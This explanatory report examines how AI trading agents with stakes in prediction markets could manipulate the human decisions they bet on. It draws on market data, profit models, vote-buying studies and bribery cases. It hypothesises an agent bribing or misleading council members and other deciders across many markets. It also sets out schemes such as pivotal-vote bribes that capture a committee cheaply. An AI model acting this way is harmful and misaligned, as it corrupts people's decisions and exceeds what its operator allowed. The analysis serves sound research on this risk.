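# How AI Agents With Financial Stakes Could Manipulate the Human Decisions They Bet On

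## Event contracts, and the AI agents that trade them

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade event contracts. An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens, and nothing if it does not. Some events are natural, such as a hurricane reaching Florida before October. Many are human decisions, such as a central bank's vote on interest rates, an election, or a coach's choice of starting player. A decider is a person whose choice determines such an event, alone or with others. Anyone who holds a contract on that choice can profit by forecasting it well or by changing it.

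AI agents now trade these contracts too. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, a messaging account or a wallet. Its operator is the person or firm that runs it and receives its profits. An agent with a stake in a decision could pay, persuade or mislead the people who make it, if it can reach them, and could do this for many decisions at once. Most documented cases of such manipulation involve human traders, so the concern about AI agents is based partly on what people have done under the same incentives and partly on what agents can now do.

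### How a contract works

Suppose a city council will vote in June on a new stadium, and a contract pays $1 if the council approves it. A trader who buys one contract at 30 cents gains 70 cents if the council approves the stadium and loses the 30 cents if it does not. Someone betting against approval puts up the other 70 cents, and the exchange holds the full dollar until the result is known.

Traders read the 30-cent price as a probability of about 30% because that is the estimate at which a buyer expects to break even. If a trader puts the chance of approval at *p*, buying at 30 cents gains 70 cents with probability *p* and loses 30 cents with probability 1 − *p*. The expected gain in dollars is 0.70*p* − 0.30(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.30. A trader who puts the chance at 40% expects to make 10 cents a contract and buys, while one who puts it at 20% takes the other side. Buying pushes the price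 up and selling pushes it down until the two roughly balance. The US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, describes prices in these terms in its proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), and contrasts them with sports gambling, where the betting company typically sets the odds.

An event contract's price only approximates the probability of the event. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that prices are informative but biased in a known direction, because traders overpay for unlikely outcomes and underpay for likely ones. A price also depends on how much money each trader commits, so it is not an average of what traders believe.

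Accuracy also varies with liquidity, which is how much a trader can buy or sell before the price moves appreciably. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) scored forecasts of the 2024 US presidential race by their squared error, where lower is better. Four large betting markets scored between 0.166 and 0.185, while three models built on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252. One of the four markets was Kalshi, a CFTC-regulated exchange that supplied the study's trading data. But in 24 US House races, where Kalshi's contracts drew under $250,000 in total, a poll-based model did better than the market.

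A trader can sell before the council votes. If the price rises from 30 to 45 cents in May, a trader who bought at 30 can sell for a profit of 15 cents, whatever happens in June. Traders can therefore profit from a change in what other traders expect, even if the decision never changes.

If a trader holds the contract to the end, the payout depends on settlement, the ruling on whether the event happened. The contract's terms name a settlement source, the record or body that the ruling relies on. For the stadium, this might be the council's published minutes. Kalshi makes the ruling itself. Polymarket, the other leading exchange, has long relied on an outside system in which someone proposes an answer and, if others dispute it, holders of a digital token vote.

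### Three ways to cheat

The law and finance literature sorts market manipulation into three classes, and Macey and Enriques carry the scheme over from securities to event contracts:

- Trade-based manipulation moves the price through buying and selling alone.
- Information-based manipulation spreads false or misleading information, so that other people trade at the wrong price.
- Action-based manipulation changes the thing that the contract's value depends on.

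For the stadium contract, these might be a burst of purchases that makes approval look likely, a forged statement from the mayor, and a bribe to a council member.

Price manipulation is trading to push a price away from what the trader believes the contract is worth. Outcome manipulation is changing the event itself, for example with a bribe, to profit from a contract on it. False information can be used for both. A forged statement aimed at traders distorts the price, while the same statement sent to council members may change their votes.

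Event contracts differ most from shares when it comes to action-based manipulation. A company's share price depends on years of future earnings, which no single act usually determines, whereas an event contract's payoff may depend on one person's vote. Macey and Enriques use the term "corruption-prone event contracts" for those whose payoff depends on events that market participants can materially influence, directly or through people under their influence. They would keep such contracts off exchanges.

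### The size of the market

The CFTC put trading on its registered prediction markets at more than $25 billion in 2025, a small amount compared with the roughly $31 trillion notional value of the futures markets it oversees. Macey and Enriques, citing the same CFTC document, report that the number of listed contracts rose from about 220 in all of 2021 to more than 8,000 in May 2026 alone.

Trading has since far exceeded the 2025 total. Combined monthly volume on Kalshi and Polymarket worldwide rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July, according to *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026), an analysis for the Pew Research Center. It was $0.8 billion in July 2024. Kalshi alone handled about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gouker, 2026, *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings*). In one week of late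 September, the industry traded $19.46 billion, 80.5% of it on Kalshi (ReadWrite, 2026, *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B*). These totals cover different sets of exchanges and should not be combined into one series, but no plausible adjustment would reverse the trend.

Much of the money is on sport. Radde attributes most of the summer's growth to it, and about $68 billion went on parlays at Kalshi that quarter, which are bets that pay only if several things all happen. Elections and official decisions are therefore a smaller part of the business than the totals suggest. But athletes and referees make decisions too, and a contract on a single play may depend on one athlete or referee.

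### How much of the trading is automated

Polymarket is the best place to look because it records every trade on a public blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read. Kalshi publishes nothing comparable about its users. Polymarket's accounts are called wallets, and *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that one person may use several wallets and several people may share one.

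*How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), by the blockchain data company Bitquery, gives the most thorough count of machine-run wallets on the exchange. It covers 1.65 billion trades by 2.3 million wallets between September 2025 and August 2026. Bitquery classed a wallet as machine-run if, in at least one month, it placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically left less than a minute between orders. The 12,685 wallets that met this definition, about 0.5% of the total, made 63% of the trades and 28% of the trading by value. By August 2026, trades with a machine-run wallet on at least one side accounted for 49% of the money matched, up from about a quarter a year earlier.

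Journalists at Bloomberg reached a higher figure with a looser test. Silverman, Popper and Patino's *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains* uses the finance professor Joshua Della Vedova's definition of a bot, which is any wallet that averaged at least 50 trades on the days it was active or made 1,000 trades in all. PYMNTS's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money as Top Accounts Win Big* reports that, in the same analysis, 5% of wallets made 75% of the volume. The data ran from the start of 2025 to the spring of 2026, so a wallet could reach 1,000 trades by making about two a day, which a keen human bettor could easily manage. Bitquery's test is safer, but it misses bots that trade slowly or take breaks.

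Evidence of automated trading on Kalshi is weaker. Crane and Strumpf found that in the month before the 2024 election, 79% of the volume in Kalshi's election markets came from traders who each made more than 5,000 trades. Each of them averaged more than 150 trades a day, which suggests but doesn't prove that they used software.

Automation does not guarantee a profit. The high-volume wallets in the Bloomberg analysis made $131 million in total, but most of them lost money. Bitquery found that the machine-run wallets as a group lost slightly over nine days in August 2026, even before fees. The two analyses cover different periods and use different definitions of a bot, so both may be right.

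Bitquery also found that automated trading is less common in longer contracts. Machine-run wallets accounted for 55% of the money traded in the last 15 minutes before settlement and 16% of that traded more than a week ahead. Fast markets on the price of bitcoin leave no time to influence anyone. A contract on a council vote or a cabinet appointment may run for weeks, and people still do most of the trading in these longer contracts.

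### Fixed-rule bots and language-model agents

None of these counts separates two different kinds of software. A fixed-rule bot follows instructions a programmer wrote in advance, such as buying whenever the same contract is cheaper on one exchange than on another. It cannot write to a council member unless somebody has programmed it to. A language-model agent is built around the kind of model that powers chatbots. It reads news and messages, works out what to do next, and uses whatever tools its operator has connected. Such an agent might spend ten minutes on a decision and trade four times a day. Bitquery's test would then class it as a person, so the best available count is likely to miss the software that matters most for outcome manipulation.

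Such agents are already trading. *Prediction Arena* (2026) is a benchmark that gives language-model agents real money to trade on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Polymarket, its agents can place orders, search for markets, do research, store beliefs about things like market sentiment, and write plans for later rounds of trading. Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* describes a commercial product, Polystrat, an autonomous agent that trades on Polymarket around the clock for its user.

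Established brokers have begun to allow trading by AI agents. In September 2026 the investing app Public announced that its users could have AI agents trade event contracts through a partnership with Kalshi (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). Polymarket has a software interface that lets programs place the same bets as people on its website. The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken lets operators control an agent's powers in detail, though its documentation does not concern event contracts. By default, an agent there can look at prices and make practice trades. The operator can separately permit it to place live orders and to start withdrawals.

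### How well AI forecasts

Current AI systems forecast well, so they have reason to trade in prediction markets even if they don't cheat. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a regular contest between AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The difference is far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935), which means that two equally good teams would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

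Four of the professionals beat every bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so the near-tie holds for the best systems but not for whatever a hobbyist might build. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* draws a similar conclusion from a different benchmark, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

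Good forecasts do not always make money. Silverman and colleagues recount Della Vedova's finding that ordinary traders on Polymarket picked the right outcome more often than bots did but still lost money, because they bought late and at bad prices. If many agents forecast about equally well, the price will soon reflect most of the information any of them has, and each agent will probably earn less from honest forecasting. An agent's influence over the outcome does not lose value this way, because the other agents do not share it.

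### A stake, a message and a payment

Forecasting and trading alone give an agent no influence over a decider. It also needs a way to reach people, and perhaps something to offer them. Both are already available. Mavrou reports in *AI Agents Can Trade Markets While You Sleep* that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can answer its user's WhatsApp messages and place bets on Polymarket while the user sleeps. Some users claim profits of up to $12,000 a week. Another claimed in a viral post that the agent had signed them up for a $2,997 course after watching some videos. There is little evidence for either claim beyond the users' word.

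Mavrou also describes Coinbase's Agentic Wallets, which let an AI agent spend, earn and trade by itself. Developers can cap how much the agent spends and how often it pays. These caps protect the operator from an unexpectedly large bill, but they don't distinguish a payment for data from a payment to someone whose vote the agent has bet on.

Mavrou reports no case of an agent making the second kind of payment, but existing technology would be enough to do it. In the stadium example, an agent could buy approval contracts at 30 cents, write to each council member from its messaging account, and send money to any of them from the wallet that paid for the contracts. A human trader could do all of this by hand, but an agent could do it overnight for dozens of votes in dozens of cities, and its operator might never read the messages.

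## When changing an outcome pays better than predicting it

Suppose a trader holds 100,000 of the stadium contracts, bought at 30 cents each, and 30% is a fair estimate of the chance of approval. If the trader can raise that chance to 90%, each contract becomes worth 60 cents more on average, and the position gains $60,000.

The intervention costs something, and the trader may get caught. A trader who holds *N* contracts and can raise the probability of the event by *D*, at a cost *c* and with a chance *d* of a penalty *F*, expects to gain:

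*N* × *D* − *c* − *d* × *F*

If the intervention costs $5,000 and carries no risk, the stadium trader gains $55,000. A 10% chance of a $500,000 penalty reduces that gain by $50,000 on average, to $5,000. Rearranging the formula gives the smallest position that makes the intervention worthwhile, (*c* + *d* × *F*) / *D*, which is about 8,300 contracts without the penalty and 91,700 with it.

An honest forecaster seldom has an advantage this large. A trader who learns through research that the chance of approval is really 40% expects to make $10,000 on the same 100,000 contracts, while the trader who changes the vote expects to make $60,000 before costs.

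The formula ignores the risk that the stadium trader, who still fails one time in ten, will lose the full $30,000 stake. Using it also means putting a dollar value on things like prison or a ruined career. And *c* has to include whatever the trader would lose from the outcome itself. Robin Hanson, an economist who designed some of the early prediction markets, gives an example in a chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* (2006). An employee who stands to gain $200 in professional reputation if a project finishes on time will prefer to finish on time even while holding a bet that pays $100 if it finishes late.

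Real penalties can be far below $500,000. In July 2026 the CFTC settled with former congressman George Santos, who had traded a Kalshi contract on whether he would attend the State of the Union while posting misleading statements about his plans. Macey and Enriques report that Santos had to give up about $17,570 in gains, pay a $17,500 penalty and stop trading for three years. Leaving aside the ban and any legal costs, a trader facing those terms would expect to profit if the chance of getting caught was below about 50%.

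### How liquidity limits the gain

Few people would sell 100,000 contracts on a council vote at 30 cents. As the trader buys, the price rises and each additional contract brings a smaller gain. A thin market, meaning one with little liquidity, therefore limits *N*.

The limit is easiest to calculate for a market run by an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and raises its price as people buy. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes one built on a proper scoring rule, a formula that pays forecasters the most, on average, for stating the probability they believe, provided they cannot affect the event. Under Hanson's rule, a trader who moves the price from *p* to *r* receives *b* × ln(*r*/*p*) if the event happens and *b* × ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)) if it does not, where ln is the natural logarithm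 and *b* is a sum chosen by whoever funds the market. The larger *b* is, the more money it takes to move the price.

If the intervention makes the true probability *r*, the trader's expected gain from trading is:

*b* × [*r* ln(*r*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*))]

With *b* = $10,000, a starting price of 0.3 and a probability of 0.9 after the intervention, the trader buys about 30,400 contracts at an average of 64 cents, which moves the price to 0.9. The trader wins $10,986 nine times in ten and loses $19,459 one time in ten, for an average profit of about $7,940. This is the highest expected profit available, because under a proper scoring rule the trader does best by moving the price exactly to the true probability.

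After the $5,000 cost of the intervention, the gain is only about $2,940. With a $500,000 penalty, a 0.6% chance of getting caught is enough to cancel that gain. Even complete control over the vote would bring in only about $12,040 before costs.

Thin markets reduce the reward for honest forecasting even more. The trader who learns that the chance is 40% can expect to make only $226 from this market maker, so changing the vote pays about 35 times as much before costs. The LessWrong post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* shows that, under this rule, the expected profit from learning a fact is *b* times the amount of information the fact carries about the event. The market maker pays the same rate for information whether a trader discovered it or created it by changing the event.

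The limit assumes that the trader starts with no contracts, that the starting price was accurate before the intervention, and that nobody else trades afterwards. If other people keep pushing the price back down to 30 cents, the trader can buy again and profit from them too. Polymarket matches buyers with sellers instead of using Hanson's rule, so the limit there is the number of contracts that other people will sell for less than 90 cents.

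A trader can buy a large number of contracts for little money when the price is very low. Macey and Enriques describe a trader who spent $38,533 on contracts that Nicolás Maduro would be out of power by the end of January 2026. The trader bought roughly 520,000 contracts at an average of 7.4 cents each and made a profit of about $485,000. The trader seems to have had inside information rather than influence over the event, but someone with influence could have bought the same position.

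### Why sabotage for profit has been rare

Traders can take much larger positions in stock markets than in prediction markets, yet in a 2006 chapter Hanson found no example of anyone profiting from sabotage in stock markets. The closest case was Roger Duronio, an employee of the brokerage PaineWebber, who put $20,000 into options that would pay if the firm's share price fell and then set off a destructive program on 1,000 of its computers. The program caused $3 million in damage, but the share price did not fall, and the authorities soon caught him.

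Hanson offers two reasons. First, people with money and people able to do the damage have trouble finding each other in secret, because each approach to a possible accomplice risks exposure. Second, many other things also move prices, so an investor would need to back many acts of sabotage to be fairly confident of a profit. Someone well placed to commit one act is rarely well placed to commit several.

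Hanson's later post *Market Sabotage is Rare* concludes that successful sabotage seems to involve individuals who trade with their own money, do the harm themselves and feel fairly safe from detection. Hanson expects even less sabotage in prediction markets, where less money is at stake, unless the event is much easier to influence than a company's share price. Many event contracts are on events that are this easy to influence.

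### Evidence from five-minute bitcoin contracts

One Polymarket contract pays $1 if bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. A holder can try to change the result by buying or selling bitcoin just before the window closes. The contract depends on a price rather than a human decision, but it is a good test of the profit condition because *D* and *c* vary from one window to the next.

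*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studied trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After Polymarket launched the contract in February 2026, the net flow of orders on Binance in the last ten seconds of each window jumped by about 50%. The jump was 3.9 times as large in windows where the result was nearly even, so a small push was most likely to change it. The windows with the most unusual bursts of trading also occurred disproportionately at night and on weekends, when a given sum moves the price of bitcoin the most.

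These pushes seem to have changed results. A side that traders gave at least a 90% chance just before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when a burst of trading went against it. The price also partly reversed within ten seconds, which one would not expect if real news had caused the burst and overturned the result.

Dai and colleagues identified 821 wallets as likely manipulators. Over two months, these wallets made $8.2 million in the windows with unusual bursts and broke even in the rest. The researchers selected them by their profits and had no direct evidence of intent, so some may have profited by luck. The records do not show whether a person or a program controlled each wallet.

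In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, which soon covered the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as far, so *D* is much smaller. Polymarket removed most of the incentive this way, without catching or punishing anyone. In the 79 days before the change, 921 wallets that met the researchers' test made $7.4 million in the suspicious windows, and over the next 79 days they made $8,000. Some of that fall may reflect luck, since the researchers chose the wallets for their earlier winnings. But the bursts of trading also largely disappeared, and the remaining ones no longer helped the side they favoured.

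### When traders push in opposite directions

Every contract has someone on the other side, who may also be able to influence the event. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) shows mathematically that the two sides' efforts usually don't cancel out.

In their model, employees bet on whether a project will succeed and can also help or hinder it. They start with different opinions, receive private information and learn from the market price. Each employee's final estimate *π* of the chance of success satisfies:

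log(*π*/(1 − *π*)) = log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) + *S* + *M*

The left side is the log-odds of success, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. On the right, *q* is the employee's initial estimate, *S* is the combined weight of everyone's private information, and *M* is the sum of everyone's manipulation, with effort to help the project counted as positive and effort to hinder it as negative. Each employee pays for their own effort, and the cost rises more steeply as the effort grows.

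The first result is that people manipulate the project in the direction of their bets, helping it if they bet on success and hindering it if they bet on failure. This holds even for small bets, because in this model the first bit of effort has almost no downside. A fixed penalty, such as a serious risk of dismissal for any manipulation, would deter people with small positions.

For two equally cautious traders, Ottaviani and Sørensen then show that the opposing efforts cancel exactly only when the price is one half. The same push on the log-odds changes the probability most when the probability is near 50%. Suppose the optimist puts the chance of success at 40% and the pessimist at 10%. A small push that the optimist expects to move the chance by 4.8 percentage points would move it by only about 1.8 points in the pessimist's view. The optimist expects a larger effect from the same effort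 and therefore pushes harder. The net effect is to make success more likely when the price is below one half and less likely when it is above.

Each trader spends effort that the other partly undoes. The company is also worse off, because people who might otherwise have left its project alone are now working against it. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that everyone knows manipulation is possible and allows for it. Under their particular assumption about how people treat risk, the price is still a sensible estimate of the project's chance of success, but the market itself has changed that chance.

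### When the voters themselves trade

A council member who buys the stadium contract needs nobody's help to influence the vote. Chakraborty and Das (2016), in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, model this situation with two voters, Alice and Bob:

1. Alice and Bob each receive a private hint, 0 or 1, about how good the proposal is.
2. Alice trades first with an automated market maker. The price starts at 0.5, and she can move it up or down.
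3. Bob may or may not trade after her. Alice knows the probability that he will.
4. Both vote 0 or 1, and the contract pays the average of their votes, which is $0, 50 cents or $1.

If Bob doesn't trade, he votes honestly, following his hint. Alice always tries to make as much money as she can, and so does Bob if he trades.

Suppose Alice raises the price. She has now bet on a high result, so she will vote 1 whatever her hint was, and Bob can work this out from the price. If he also votes 1, the contract pays $1, and he profits by pushing the price up to 1. If he votes 0, the contract pays 50 cents, and he profits by pushing the price back to 0.5. Under the logarithmic rule, he earns more by agreeing with Alice if she stopped below 0.8, and more by opposing her if she went above it. If Alice lowers the price instead, the corresponding threshold is 0.2.

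When Bob is likely enough to trade, Alice's best move is to push the price to exactly 0.8 or 0.2. This earns her the most profit she can take while leaving Bob enough to go along with her. He then moves the price to 1 or 0, they vote the same way, and the market maker pays them both. Alice gets 67.81% of the total and Bob gets 32.19%, or about $4,700 and $2,230 when *b* = $10,000. They don't need to speak to each other, because Bob can learn all he needs from the price.

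If Bob is unlikely to trade, he will probably vote honestly. So Alice estimates the average of their two votes and sets the price there.

Chakraborty and Das call these the high-participation and low-participation equilibria. In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Even a small chance that Bob will trade can count as "high" participation. In one of their examples under the logarithmic rule, Alice has only a 52% chance of guessing Bob's hint correctly, and collusion becomes her best strategy once the chance that he will trade exceeds 17%. In another, she has an 82% chance of guessing correctly, and the chance that he will trade only has to exceed 4%.

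The shorter paper by Chakraborty and Das (2014), *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, sets out what an outsider could learn from the prices:

| | Bob is unlikely to trade | Bob is likely to trade |
|---|---|---|
| Price after Alice trades | Her best estimate of the result | 0.2 or 0.8, whatever the exact odds |
| Final price if Bob trades | The actual result | The actual result |
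| Final price if Bob stays out | Alice's best estimate | 0.2 or 0.8 |

If Bob trades, the final price is always exactly right, because he knows both votes. This holds whether or not the traders voted as their hints suggested, so an accurate price is poor evidence that nobody tampered with the event.

The model has no penalties, and its two traders' votes fully determine the result. Chakraborty and Das sketch a version that adds honest voters. It still has two kinds of equilibrium, but the traders control only part of the outcome.

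### Full control at almost no cost

On a call with investors on 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, showed how small *c* can be. According to Coinbase's *Q3 25 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), he said near the end that he had been "tracking the prediction market about what Coinbase will say", then added the words Bitcoin, Ethereum, Blockchain, Staking and Web3.

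Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reports that Kalshi and Polymarket users had bet $84,000 on which words people would say on the call. Armstrong could raise the probability of any listed word not yet spoken to almost 100% in a second, at no cost, by saying it. Nothing in his remark suggests that he held any of the contracts, so the incident shows that he could control the outcome but is not a known case of manipulation for profit.

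The head of a large company would care little about $84,000, but it could matter to an assistant who drafts the speech. Macey and Enriques argue that the danger grows as contracts narrow, for example from a team's season record to a single word or a referee's call. But narrow contracts may attract less money, which limits the profit. National elections attract far more, but swaying a large electorate costs so much that *c* will usually exceed the gain. The profit condition is easiest to meet between these extremes, where a few people make a decision that many others bet on.

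### What AI agents could change

The formula suggests several ways in which AI agents could make outcome manipulation more profitable. These are inferences, not findings about how agents behave.

Agents could greatly reduce *c* when the intervention consists of research and messages. They would not make a bribe cheaper, and they can do little about an event that requires someone to be physically present. How far they can raise *D* depends on whom they can reach and how persuasive they are. An agent could also cheaply search thousands of contracts for those where *D* is likely to be large, such as a close vote on a small committee.

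The effect on *d* is harder to predict. An agent leaves records, and the more people it contacts, the more likely someone is to report it. But a council member who receives a well-argued email can't easily tell that the sender has bet on the vote. The penalty also falls on the operator, so an agent told only to maximise trading profits may ignore that risk unless the operator includes it in the agent's goal. Operators could also use a reward formula that removes the incentive to interfere.

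The biggest change may be how many markets one operator can work on at once. That would ease both of Hanson's obstacles to sabotage, because an agent can combine the money with the work without a human accomplice and can make many attempts.

Across 100 markets like the one with *b* = $10,000, each offering at most $7,940 before costs, an operator spending $5,000 per intervention would make about $294,000 if nobody found out. If an agent could achieve the same effect for $50 per intervention, the total would be about $789,000. That assumption is generous because cheap messages may well have less influence than a $5,000 effort.

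Intervening in so many markets also raises the chance of discovery. If each intervention has an independent 1% chance of exposure, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 will be discovered. Suppose any discovery leads to a single $500,000 penalty for the whole operation. The expected penalty is then about $317,000, so on average the operator paying $5,000 per intervention loses money, while the one paying $50 still makes about $472,000. If one discovery instead led investigators to all 100 trades, and each carried its own $500,000 penalty, the expected penalty would be nearly $32 million, and neither operator would have a financial reason to try.

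## Paying people for their votes and decisions

The profit formula uses a single number for the cost of an intervention. But when the intervention is a payment to a decider, the cost depends heavily on whether the buyer gets the decision they paid for.

Research on vote buying centres on two problems. The buyer has to check how the seller voted, and each side has to trust the other to keep its promise. A seller who is paid before voting can still vote as they like, and a buyer who promises to pay afterwards can refuse. Vote selling is illegal in most places, so neither side can enforce the deal in court.

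Both problems are worst in a large election with secret ballots and mildest when one person acts in public. The evidence on bribery is about human buyers, most of whom wanted to win an election or a sporting bet.

### Working around the secret ballot

A voter who marks a ballot alone cannot prove how they voted, even if they want to. Vote buyers have responded in three main ways.

Buyers can pay for turnout, which is easier to check than how someone voted. *Big Data Analytics and How to Buy an Election* (Sønderholm, Mainz and Uhrenfeldt, 2021) explains that every US state keeps a list showing whether each person voted, but not how. A buyer could therefore confirm that a supporter had voted or that an opponent had stayed at home, though federal law bans paying for either. Keeping an opponent at home changes the margin by only one vote, instead of the two gained by winning them over.

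Buyers can also deal with the same people repeatedly. A voter who hopes to be paid at the next election has a reason to comply at this one, and a buyer who will need votes again has a reason to pay. Susan Stokes's *Perverse Accountability* (2005) models party politics in Argentina this way. The arrangement works only if the party has some idea of how people voted. A trader who cares only about the outcome of a single vote has no such history with the voters and little prospect of building one.

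Finally, buyers can use brokers, local people who know the voters, make the offers and report back.

### What happened to 14,090 bought votes

*Dilemmas of Electoral Clientelism* (Wang and Kurzman, 2007) describes one broker network in Taiwan. Wang spent two months in 1993 with the campaign of a candidate for county executive. The candidate's party, the Kuomintang, had long governed the island and routinely bought votes illegally. The researchers used internal records from one township of about 21,000 voters to compare the votes the party bought with the votes it received.

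The campaign had 647 people buying votes in the township, about one for every 21 votes bought. They dealt mainly with relatives, friends and neighbours, who would have found it awkward to report them. They paid voters about $10 each, usually on the night before the election, so that a rival had no time to outbid the party.

The records list 14,090 bought votes, but the candidate received only 7,691 votes in the township. At least 45.4% of the purchases therefore did not produce a vote for the candidate. The shortfall ranged from 21% in one precinct to 63% in another.

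The real failure rate was probably higher, because some of the 7,691 voters may have supported the candidate without being on the list. But some failures happened because brokers kept part or all of the money, not because voters broke a promise. A senior campaign official said theft did not explain the whole gap, but nobody measured how much it did explain. The 45.4% is therefore a failure rate for the whole operation, and the share of paid voters who voted for someone else could be lower.

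The party had other trouble with its brokers. Good brokers were scarce, and one said all eight candidates in an election had asked for help. In another township, the party gave two rival factions enough money to buy 20,000 votes between them, but only about 18,000 people could vote there.

The candidate still won, with 51.3% of the vote against a popular incumbent. But Wang and Kurzman estimate that buying votes at the same rate across the county would have cost more than $4 million, with staff, commissions and advertising costing at least as much again. A trader who spent $8 million to raise a candidate's chance of winning by 50 percentage points would need 16 million contracts to break even, and few local elections attract that much trading.

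The legal risk of vote-buying in Taiwan was modest. *Politics and Judiciary Verdicts on Vote-Buying Litigation in Taiwan* (Wu and Huang, 2004) collected court records from nine counties and cities for 1990 to 1999. In cases about national elections, local courts ruled on 4,637 defendants from outside the two main parties, sending 66 to prison and giving 4,222 probation. The defendants included people accused of taking bribes as well as people accused of paying them.

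### Experiments with voters

Two field experiments suggest that money can influence voters even when nobody can check their ballots. In *Is Vote Buying Effective?* (2014), the economist Pedro Vicente studied a campaign against vote buying that visited randomly chosen areas before the 2006 presidential election in São Tomé and Príncipe. Voters it reached reported being less influenced by money when voting than voters elsewhere did. Turnout also fell in those areas, and the incumbent did better.

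Vicente concludes that vote buying had increased turnout and helped challengers. The evidence is indirect because the experiment varied a campaign against vote buying, not the payments themselves.

In *Temptation in Vote-Selling* (2018), Hicken and colleagues tested whether promises could reduce vote selling in the Philippines. They invited some randomly chosen voters to promise not to sell their votes, and others to promise to vote according to their conscience even if they took money. The first promise reduced vote selling by 10.9 percentage points in the race with the smallest payments, and by less where candidates paid more. The second was significantly less effective, possibly because some people take the money intending to vote as they please and then feel obliged to return the favour.

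### How to capture a committee for five dollars

A small committee is easier to bribe than an electorate. Wu and Huang judge that vote buying in Taiwan was most effective when assembly members chose their speaker, because the buyer had only a few people to monitor. Many councils also vote in public, so a buyer can see how each member voted.

Ernesto Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2007) shows that a buyer may be able to control a committee at almost no cost. To do so, the buyer has to offer each member a bribe that depends on whether their vote is pivotal, meaning it changes the result given everyone else's votes.

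Suppose all five members of the council oppose the stadium, and its approval would cost each of them the equivalent of $10,000. A trader offers each member $10,100 for a vote in favour that turns out to be pivotal and $1 for a vote in favour that does not. A vote against earns nothing. Each member then faces these outcomes:

| Other members voting in favour | If this member votes against | If this member votes in favour |
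|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Rejected: $0 | Rejected: gains $1 |
| 2 | Rejected: $0 | Approved: gains $100 |
| 3 or 4 | Approved: loses $10,000 | Approved: loses $9,999 |

Voting in favour is better in every row, so all five members do it. The council approves the stadium 5–0, so no single vote is pivotal, and the trader pays $5 in total. The members lose $49,995 between them. Each member does better by accepting, even though all five would have been better off if they had all refused.

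A trader who simply bought three votes would have paid about $30,000. If the trader held 100,000 approval contracts bought at 30 cents each, approval would bring a $70,000 profit either way.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The members believe the large promise.** If exactly three members voted in favour, all three votes would be pivotal and the trader would owe $30,300. Members who doubt that the trader has the money, or would hand it over, may not accept.
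- **The members care only about the result and the money.** If voting for the stadium costs a member $2,000 in lost support whatever the result, the trader has to cover that too, and the bill for five members rises above $10,000. A guilty conscience or fear of prosecution has a similar effect.
- **The members cannot agree to refuse.** Colleagues who trust one another could turn the offer down together. Any one of them could also report it.
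- **The committee does not need to be unanimous.** If approval required all five votes, each vote in favour would be pivotal when the other four members complied. The trader would then owe $50,500.
- **The trader can see who voted which way.** A secret ballot hides this unless the result is unanimous.

A little uncertainty about the votes does not change much. If each member independently ignored the offer 10% of the time, the chance of exactly three votes in favour would be 7.3%, and the trader would pay about $2,200 on average.

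The result might also not hold if there is a rival buyer, such as a trader who has bet against approval. But competition does not always make votes expensive. In *Vote Buying* (2008), Eddie Dekel, Matthew Jackson and Asher Wolinsky model two parties that take turns raising their offers to voters. If the parties have to pay up front, the weaker one can foresee being outbid and has little reason to spend anything, so the winner may get the votes cheaply. If each party promises to pay only when it wins, the loser pays nothing and can keep bidding, which forces the winner to promise more.

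### When one person decides

A buyer who needs only one person's decision does not have to worry about how anyone else will vote. In November 2025, US prosecutors charged baseball pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz of the Cleveland Guardians with rigging pitches for gamblers. The gamblers used online sportsbooks, not prediction markets, but a trader holding an event contract on a single pitch would have the same incentive to rig it.

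According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *Two Current Major League Baseball Players Charged in Sports Betting* (2025), Clase began helping gamblers in about May 2023. They bet on the speed and type of particular pitches, knowing in advance what Clase would throw. Clase often threw the pitch into the dirt so that the umpire would call a ball. The gamblers won at least $400,000 on these pitches, according to the indictment.

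The indictment alleges that the gamblers agreed to pay Ortiz and Clase $5,000 each for one pitch by Ortiz in June 2025, and $7,000 each for another later that month. They won at least $60,000 on Ortiz's pitches, so the promised bribes came to at most 40% of the winnings.

A revised indictment in February 2026 added at least five games. It also described text messages in which Clase used code words such as "rooster" and "chicken" (Bloomberg Law, *MLB Pitcher Used 'Rooster' Texts to Tip Off Bettors, US Says*, 2026).

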